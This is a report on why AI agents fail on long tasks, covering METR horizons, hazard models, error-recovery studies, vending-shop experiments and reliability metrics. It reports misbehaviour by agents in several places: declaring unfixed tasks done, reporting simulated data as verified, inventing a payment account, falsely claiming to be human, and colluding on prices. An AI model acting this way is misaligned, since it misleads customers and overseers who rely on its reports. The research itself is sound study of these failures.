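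Naam's ratios are probably too large. He had to convert scores on a general index of AI capability into METR horizons, and he discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff give to an agent may be impossible. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to this, because no agent could reach 80% if more than one task in five were impossible at every length. But a large gap remains plausible, because OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite.

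### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but does not explain why. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is always the same if it has not failed yet. A minute here is a minute of the time a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

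success = 2^(−t/h)

This is the pⁿ model with n counting units of human working time instead of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, whether an hour of work is counted as one unit or as six ten-minute units.

The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh as long and the 99% horizon a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which matches the prediction within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

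Human success rates did not fall as a constant hazard rate predicts. About half the human attempts succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours under a constant hazard rate, but more than 20% succeeded. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting themselves. He also noted that the pattern could come from pooling people of different ability. The strongest people account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the group's hazard rate appears to fall even if each person's stays constant.

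In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about agents as well. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credited an analysis that Gus Hamilton had carried out the month before. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive. It adds one number, k, to Ord's model:

success = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

When k = 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task gets longer. Hamilton found values clustered around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for people. Ord was convinced because k was below 1 for every model by a statistically significant margin. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. At k = 0.6, the hazard rate at hour ten is about 40% of the rate at hour one.

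The effect is large at high reliability. To find the 80% horizon, set success to 0.8, which gives (t/h)ᵏ = log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322, and so t = h × 0.322^(1/k). For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the three curves give:

| Success rate required | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull (k = 0.6) | METR's logistic curve (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
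| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |

The agent with the falling hazard does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than an agent with a constant hazard and the same ten-hour horizon. It succeeds on 20% of 40-hour tasks, against 6% for the constant-hazard agent. A person with the same horizon and a k of 0.37 would succeed on 31% of 40-hour tasks but only 80% of half-hour tasks, compared with 89% for the agent with the falling hazard.

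The logistic curve also gives 20% at 40 hours, so long tasks do not help choose between it and the Weibull. In Hamilton's comparison, the logistic fit slightly better. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. He notes that the fitted Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Yet he thinks much useful work needs 99% reliability.

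Testing more short tasks may not show which curve is right, because faulty tasks can hide the differences between them. For the same ten-hour agent, a five-minute task should succeed 99.4% of the time under a constant hazard, 99.2% under the logistic curve and 96.2% under the Weibull. One faulty task in a set of 30 would raise the failure rate by about three percentage points, as much as the difference between the logistic and the Weibull. Faulty tasks are common even in careful tests. When METR revised its original 170 tasks, it removed 15 and updated 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon partly for this reason. Measuring a 99% horizon would also require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

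The shape of the curve also affects forecasts. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does under a constant hazard, and about three years after under a Weibull with k = 0.6. Ord's original estimate was four years, based on a slower doubling time of seven months. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. A participant in the online discussion *METR Time Horizons* noticed the 50% and 80% horizons diverging for recent models, possibly because of measurement noise. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human k, since its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average, and he was "pretty puzzled" when it did not.

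METR records whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong, so the curve compares different tasks rather than following one run through time. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard even if the agent's hazard on each task is constant, so a k below 1 does not show that an agent becomes more careful as it works. The thirds in GPT-5's results suggest that much of the effect comes from this mixture.

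### Length as a sign of difficulty

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton offers a different explanation for why longer tasks fail more often, arguing that they are more likely to contain one especially hard part, which decides the result. Bradley–Terry is a statistical model of contests such as chess games, in which each player's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the players' strengths.

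In Hilton's version the contest is between a model and a task. The task draws a number of random values in proportion to its length, nT, and the model draws nM values that represent its ability. The model succeeds if its highest value beats the task's highest. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest of all, so:

success = nM / (nM + nT)

This is METR's logistic curve with b = 1, and the model's 50% horizon is the length at which nT equals nM. Hilton's account therefore predicts the slope b, which METR leaves as a free parameter. When he ran METR's published code on 14 AI models, he found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13, including 1.01 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most were a little below 1, as he would expect if human times measure difficulty imprecisely. The slope for people was 0.56.

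Hilton admits that both accounts are incomplete, since Ord's ignores recovery from small errors and his own ignores failures on all but the hardest part. He thinks the data are too noisy to fit a model that combines the two. In reply, Ord found it odd to compare only the highest values, and suggested modelling a task as a series of challenges of varying difficulty that the agent must pass one after another. He treated the constant hazard as a first approximation and expected a better model to improve on it.

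The remedy depends on which account is right. If failures come from many small risks, lowering the error rate at every step will let an agent finish longer tasks. If success depends on one hard part, extra care on the easy steps will help little, and an employer should find the hard part and give it to a person.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose almost linearly outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This also weakens the estimates of the 99%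 horizon, because the constant-hazard figure of nine minutes and the logistic figure of six minutes both fall in the flat range, where a curve that assumes steadily rising difficulty is least reliable.

### Where success breaks down

METR's suite compares different tasks of different lengths, whereas Wang, Bai and colleagues, in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), lengthened individual tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, defines a task's length as the fewest useful actions a perfect agent would need. Buying wireless headphones under $200 on a website has a length of eight, regardless of how many attempts an agent needs.

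They lengthened tasks in two ways. For operating-system and database tasks, they added necessary steps between existing ones, such as extra permission checks or filters. For web tasks and simulated robots, they combined several tasks into one, so the agent had to keep track of multiple goals. They collected more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks, using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

As tasks got longer, success held steady or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. Web agents' success dropped after very few additions to the task, while agents working with operating systems and databases held up for longer. Simulated robots' success fell steeply almost at once. One robot that reliably moved a single coloured cube failed completely when the task required three steps in a row. Outside robotics, the gaps between models narrowed after the drop because all the models were failing.

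A plateau followed by a cliff does not fit pⁿ, under which each extra step removes the same fraction of the remaining successes, so the largest losses come at the beginning. A cliff implies that the hazard rate rises with length, whereas Hamilton found that it falls. METR's suite mixes easy and hard tasks, which makes the hazard rate appear to fall and may explain part of the conflict. HORIZON also measures length in added sub-goals instead of human time, and each sub-goal can add several actions and another condition to remember. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict long-horizon reliability. Until someone measures both kinds of length on the same tasks, nobody can use a curve from one domain to predict the breaking point in another.

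Wang, Bai and colleagues also sorted the failed runs into seven types, including planning errors, misread instructions and forgotten constraints. They found that planning and memory problems became dominant as tasks grew longer. One of their database examples shows why longer tasks can go worse than a fixed error rate implies. An agent builds an intermediate table but forgets to exclude deleted records, so every later analysis that uses the table has inflated numbers, even if the agent does the analysis itself correctly.

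A language model sorted most of the failures into types. On 40 failed runs, its agreement with a human expert was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two human experts agreed less with each other, at 0.61, so the boundaries between the types are not sharp. The researchers conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to remove these failures. Their evidence is thin, because they plotted success against length only for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. On METR's software tasks, better models and harnesses have since extended the 50% horizon from a few hours to about a week.

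## Why do agents fail to notice and repair their mistakes?

Agents most often fail to repair a mistake when they get no sign that they made one. In software work, a failing test or an error message often exposes a wrong step, and the agents in the largest study of the question solved 72% of the tasks in which they had made a mistake. In general computer work, which gives less feedback, they solved 19% of such tasks. The pⁿ formula assumes that agents never repair a mistake, so its error differs greatly between these two kinds of work.

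### After the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs step by step. Terminal-Bench supplied 1,851 of them. Its agents do jobs such as system administration by typing commands into a computer, which the researchers call computer use. Another 565 runs came from SWE-bench and its variants, and 102 came from BixBench, a set of biological data analyses. Most of the runs used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

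A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something (reading a file did not count), was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two had an agreement score of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A run counted as recovered if the agent solved the task despite its first mistake.

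In a study by Rahman and colleagues, human annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs, and agents recovered in 30.5% of them. In 38.5%, the agent's written reasoning never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. In 72.6%, the agent carried on with new actions or declared the task done without correcting the mistake. When an agent did notice, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Language models judged whether the agent had noticed, and the researchers call their findings on recovery and noticing directional rather than firm.

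The overall recovery rate of 30.5% combines 72% for software agents and 19% for computer-use agents, which accounted for three-quarters of the runs with a mistake. Software agents overlooked the error in their own reasoning 76% of the time, but they often recovered because running the code produced a failing test or a crash report, and a passing test later confirmed the repair. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had fewer ways to check a fix. For example, a command that writes the wrong setting into a file may finish without an error message.

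By itself, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it. In software, agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In computer use, they recovered 18% of the time if they had noticed and 16% if they had not. The same pattern appeared under all four harnesses tested.

Annotators found no first mistake in about 43% of the failed runs. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up through several weak decisions, none clearly wrong. Some runs may also contain mistakes that the annotators missed, or that nobody could have recognised at the time. Advice to find the step where the run went wrong is of little use in these cases.

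In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. That figure includes runs with no marked mistake, which end on a correct step by definition. The published figures imply that without those runs, the share is about 40% for software and nearly 80% for computer use. A passing grade does not rule out mistakes either, because some runs graded as solved had destroyed data along the way.

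Mistakes are hard to find even when a model reads the whole run afterwards. Rahman and colleagues gave failed runs to six strong models and asked each to identify the first wrong step. The best models found it in 26.8% of software runs (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 32.3% of computer-use runs (GPT-5.5). GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in 48.7% of the software runs. Models were better at judging whether a run had failed, but they erred in opposite directions. About two in five of the software runs that GPT-5.5 flagged as failures were correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the real failures. Newer models may do better, and a small model trained on the study's labels already did. But an agent reviewing its own work has the same difficulty as these judges, and it also starts from the beliefs that led to the mistake.

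### Why wrong steps come in clusters

Agents are much more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40.4% of the time in software and 58.1% in computer use. At those rates, a streak of wrong steps lasts 1.7 steps on average in software and 2.4 in computer use.

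The two rates together predict how many steps should be wrong overall. If a is the chance of a wrong step after a correct one and b is the chance after a wrong one, the long-run share is:

share of wrong steps = a / (a + 1 − b)

This gives 4.8% for software and 11.2% for computer use. The actual shares in the labelled runs were 4.3% and 10.9%, so two numbers describe the average well.

However, they describe individual runs badly. Annotators marked no mistakes in 55% of the computer-use runs, whereas a 5.3% chance of a fresh mistake at each step would leave only 17% of 33-step runs without one. The other 45% of runs contained all 6,257 wrong steps, an average of 7.5 per run. Some combinations of task and model go wrong repeatedly while others hardly go wrong at all, as GPT-5's results in METR's tests also showed.

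Mistakes may therefore cluster because one wrong step causes the next, or because a difficult task produces many wrong steps independently. The jump from 5.3% to 58.1% could result from either. Rahman and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by having a language model classify each mistake as a root fault (a fresh error) or a cascade (a consequence of an earlier one). If an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed, the assumption is the root fault and the rejected commands that follow are cascades.

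Of 6,967 mistakes, 45.1% were faulty actions, such as invalid commands or repeats of something that had already failed. Only 35% of these were root faults, compared with 69% of reasoning errors, such as false assumptions or a wrong diagnosis of a bug. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes but 46% of first mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes. A developer who responds to error counts by improving the format of commands is therefore mostly fixing the effects of earlier mistakes.

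The share of root faults fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, as agents spent more of their steps dealing with the consequences of earlier faults. Labels from two language models agreed moderately (0.64) on which faults were root faults, so the decline is more reliable than the exact percentages. The labels agreed poorly (0.30) on the finest error categories, so a ranking of individual error types would mean little.

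### What recovery is worth

Adding recovery to the pⁿ formula takes one more term. A run can succeed in two ways: the agent makes no mistake, which has probability pⁿ, or it makes one and recovers. If r is the chance of recovery after a first mistake, then:

success = pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ) × r

Every step before the first mistake follows a correct step, so the appropriate error rates are 3.0% and 5.3%, and p is 0.970 in software and 0.947 in computer use. The recovery rates must count only runs that contained a mistake, and they do. Taking 72% of the 259 software runs with a mistake and 19% of the 829 computer-use runs gives about 344, and Rahman and colleagues report 343 runs solved despite a first mistake. With the average run lengths, the formula gives:

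| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (n) | 28 | 33 |
| Chance of a fresh mistake per step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Runs without a mistake (pⁿ) | 43% | 17% |
| Recovery after a first mistake (r) | 72% | 19% |
| Success according to the formula | 84% | 32% |
| Success in the actual runs | about 75% | about 36% |

The last row follows from the published counts. The formula comes close, but partly by luck, so it is better treated as an illustration than a forecast. It assumes that a run without a mistake always succeeds, but about a quarter of such runs failed in software and about half failed in computer use. It also underestimates how many runs contain no mistake, because mistakes cluster. In computer use, these two errors nearly cancel out.

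The formula is most useful for comparing improvements. If a computer-use agent made new mistakes as rarely as a software agent but still recovered only 19% of the time, its success over 33 steps would rise from 32% to 49%. If it recovered as often as a software agent but kept its own error rate, its success would rise to 77%. To reach 77% without better recovery, it would have to cut its error rate from 5.3% to about 1% per step. On these figures, an employer would gain more from giving the agent a reliable way to check its work than from moderately improving its accuracy.

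This conclusion depends on feedback being the reason software agents recover more often. Rahman and colleagues think it is, and the finding that noticing a mistake barely helps supports them, because it leaves the environment as the most likely source of the difference. But nobody varied only the feedback on the same task. Terminal-Bench tasks may also be harder in other ways, since half the runs without a marked mistake still failed. A survey by Chen and colleagues gives some independent support for the feedback explanation, citing evidence that a model asked to correct its own reasoning does not reliably improve without outside information.

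### Evidence that nobody used

Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Most of the tasks were questions that required web research. In these teams, one agent typically directs several others, such as a web searcher and a programmer, and the agents exchange messages.

The fault that caused the failure was usually a wrong decision or an invented fact, and it occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In one type of case, an agent gave a tool a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real key, and the tool reported success. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. Wang and colleagues cite a separate study of 1,794 coding runs with a similar pattern of early errors and late symptoms.

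In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

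Detecting a problem did not lead to its repair either. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs, and in 34 runs the team responded, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the false information, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the same loop returned in another form. This may explain why noticing a problem helped so little in Rahman and colleagues' runs, since an agent can correctly notice that it is stuck and still be wrong about the reason.

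Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan, task description or stopping rule again.

Claude, a language model, did all the annotating, with a separate copy reading each run and filling in a form of 38 fields. Wang and colleagues did not check its agreement with human annotators, but they did compare its results with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. In 59% of these, the step Claude identified as the origin was within one step of the human choice. Claude's origin was often earlier, partly because the human labels mark the decisive mistake, while Claude's were meant to mark where the false information first entered.

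A more serious limitation is that Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, which excludes any run in which an agent noticed contrary evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. Their figures show that unused evidence is common when teams fail, but not how often agents ignore evidence in general. Some of the failures also weren't the agents' fault. In 26 of 58 runs in one collection they used, the model provider's content filter crashed the directing agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

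### Choosing one step at a time

An agent may also go wrong because it picks whichever step looks best at the time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy, in which the model always takes the action with the highest immediate score without working out where it leads.

A greedy agent takes the action that looks best at the current step, even when it leads to a dead end and another action leads to the answer. Researchers have proved that whenever a scoring rule ranks one action above another, a situation can be constructed in which the preferred action earns nothing and the other earns an arbitrarily large reward. Beam search, which keeps several promising paths open, has the same problem. An agent that keeps ten paths can face ten attractive dead ends and discard the right path at the first step. In these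 constructed cases, looking one step ahead is enough to avoid the dead end, because the agent sees it before committing.

To test whether models fall into such traps, the researchers used questions that an agent answers by following links in a network of facts, for instance from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. The network always contained a route to the answer. They also built a planning method called FLARE, which simulates paths up to three steps ahead, scores each whole path and uses the scores to rate the path's first action. It then takes one action and plans again.

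| | Step by step | Beam search | Simple lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average position of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

In this setting, early choices decided the outcome. All the strategies the researchers compared did equally well when forced to take a correct first action, and all failed when forced into the trap.

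It is less clear how much of this applies to current agents. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which date from 2024. The proofs concern the worst case, so they do not show how often real tasks contain traps. They also assume that an action's score carries no reliable information about its long-term value, but a model trained by reinforcement learning on whole tasks may acquire some of that information. In a simulated household, a model trained this way succeeded 77.4% of the time without any search. A standard agent succeeded 61.3% of the time alone and 77.8% with FLARE's explicit planning.

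Lookahead also requires a way to try an action without its consequences. An agent can do this in a network of facts, where it can follow a link and come back. But an agent about to email a supplier can only predict the reply, and a plan built on several such predictions has the weakness that Hassabis described in imperfect simulations. Planning errors are still a plausible cause of failure in newer models. Rahman and colleagues' figures for first mistakes come mostly from 2025 systems, and on the HORIZON benchmark, planning errors became more prominent as tasks grew longer.

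### Agents in charge of a shop

Running a shop tests all of these weaknesses at once. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark based on this task, notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them. The feedback arrives late and mixes the effects of many choices.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 to run a simulated vending machine, with a daily fee of $2. The agent found suppliers by web search, ordered goods by email, set prices and told a second agent to restock the machine. It could read only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but could keep unlimited notes. Each model had five runs.

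Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who played for five hours. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that derailed, and on average every model stopped selling before the simulation ended. The human result comes from a single attempt, so it doesn't show how much people's results vary.

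In Claude's shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, the model first made the small error of treating an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. The rules ended the game after ten days of unpaid fees, but the model then misread them as ending it after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that did not exist, announced it was closing the business and, when the $2 fee kept appearing, tried to contact the FBI. The continuing fee was evidence that the business was still open, but the model interpreted it according to its earlier mistake.

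Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when these runs collapsed and when their context filled up, which suggests that the models were mishandling information they still had. This does not rule out memory problems altogether. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote long daily summaries in its notes and never read them back.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop, a small fridge and some baskets in the company's San Francisco office, for about a month in 2025 and lost money. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an invented payment account. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop whose customers were nearly all staff, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but within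 days it was offering them again. As in the failed teams, criticism changed the next message but not the behaviour that had caused the problem.

The agent also spent a night and a morning claiming to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer. This ended after it falsely recalled a meeting in which the security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the confusion or why it stopped. An agent's return to normal behaviour therefore does not prove that it has understood its mistake.

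In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, reported in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 largely eliminated loss-making weeks. Anthropic gave the agent a customer database, showed it the cost of each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The company counts these checks among its most effective changes, which fits the evidence that outside information helps more than reflection. But the models, tools and instructions all changed in the same period, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so nobody can measure the effect of any one change.

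Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

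Tests with outsiders went worse. A version of the shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went bankrupt after reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent trained to be helpful may tend to accept customers' claims without checking them.

Newer models last longer in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that runs for a full simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Andon Labs, the benchmark's maker, estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an August test in which three models ran competing machines for a year. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average balance of $11,182. That is five times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's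 average in the original test, but the rules differ and competition lowers what any one shop can earn, so it is more useful to compare how the models failed. GPT-5.6 Sol did not collapse, though it treated a competitor questionably by proposing a minimum price and soon undercutting it.

Forgetting is still a problem in a real shop. Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop with human staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the staff policy it had written. In September, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the shop was losing money, although its employees were satisfied.

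The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, also lets the agent choose its business. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google start real online businesses and compete for profit. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on display were losing money, with losses from $18 to $503, and they had made 12 sales between them. New businesses often lose money at first, and no human competitor started under the same conditions, so these losses do not show that people would have done better. Ten of the 15 had made no sales, so they had very little feedback on what to change.

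## Why do higher benchmark scores not make agents dependable?

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks an agent solved when it tried each one once. Two agents with the same score can differ in whether they would solve the same tasks again, whether they can tell when they have failed, and how much harm their failures do. Some work that passes a benchmark is also unfit for use. Agents have become more reliable since 2024, but on open-ended tasks their reliability has improved much less than their scores.

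### Succeeding every time

An airline that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to treat identical claims identically. The usual measure of this is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If p is the chance of solving a particular task in one attempt, then:

pass^k = average of pᵏ over all tasks

Two agents that both score 80% can differ widely in pass^8, the chance of solving a task eight times out of eight. If an agent solves every task 80% of the time, its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 17%. If it always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 is 80%. Any other agent that averages 80% has a pass^8 between 17% and 80%.

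On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each mixed task, its average success rate would be 50% and its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, would be about 33%. An agent with an even chance on every task would have the same average but a pass^8 of only 0.4%.

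The one advantage of an erratic agent is that it may succeed if it tries again. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is over 99.99% for the first agent at k = 8 but still 80% for the second. A programmer with good tests can run the erratic agent eight times and keep a version that works, but an agent handling a customer's refund request gets one attempt, and usually nobody checks the result.

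### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton made the most thorough measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, and turned them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics capture | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
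| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness (3) | How much of its success an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions use different words | Random faults in a fifth of calls, renamed data fields, and five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations |
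| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score combining the two | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | A language model reads the record of each run |

The study ran 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. It used 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

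Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent solves it in all five runs or fails it in all five. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. High consistency therefore doesn't show that an agent is skilled. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an outcome consistency of 0.76 for an old model that solved only 20.5% of the tasks. The model scored that high because it usually failed the same ones. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 0.83 for a model that solved 79.5%.

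The formula for outcome consistency changed after the first version of the study, and people still quote the old numbers. In *New Paper*, the essay that announced the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75%. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an error in the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The old range is therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. It makes agents look more erratic than the corrected scale does, though a manager who wants identical claims to get identical answers may care more about the old number.

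### How much reliability improved

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google shows how the score moved between two of the company's models:

| | GAIA success | GAIA reliability | τ-bench success | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
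| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |

On GAIA, the newer model halved the failure rate, but its reliability score closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect 1. On τ-bench, it cut failures by over a third and closed about a quarter of the gap. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable. Consistency also varies with the setting. GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 for consistency on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web can take a different route each time.

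The reliability scale is compressed, so these scores need careful reading. Across the 15 agents, average success on the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The weakest agent's reliability score is high because it gets credit for failing consistently, and because robustness compares each agent with its own normal performance. An agent that solves one task in six, and still solves one in six when the tools malfunction, gets a perfect robustness score. Comparing a steep accuracy line with a flat reliability line therefore exaggerates the difference between them.

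The predictability score has the opposite bias. The study uses the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its success rate, so a more accurate model scores higher even if it predicts its own failures no better.

The individual metrics avoid some of these problems, and they improved unevenly. Most models cope well with tool failures and changed data formats, but they vary much more in how well they handle reworded requests. This is surprising, because rewording seems a smaller obstacle than a server error. Rewording greatly reduced several models' accuracy on GAIA. An agent that reads the question slightly differently can run a different web search, and its later steps then build on the misreading. Small models were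 often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

Recent models also break fewer rules. On τ-bench the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench tasks, and the average severity of those breaches was 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm of 0.038 per task, and subtracting that from 1 gives a safety score of 0.962. The score looks reassuring even though the model broke a rule with about one customer in sixteen.

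### Agents that do not know when they have failed

Calibration, the match between an agent's average confidence and its average success, has improved noticeably in recent models overall. But on τ-bench every agent was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, modestly. Calibration was better on GAIA, where Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

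Good calibration alone is not enough for a manager to know which answers to check. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The most accurate agent on the tracker, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a discrimination score of 0.54.

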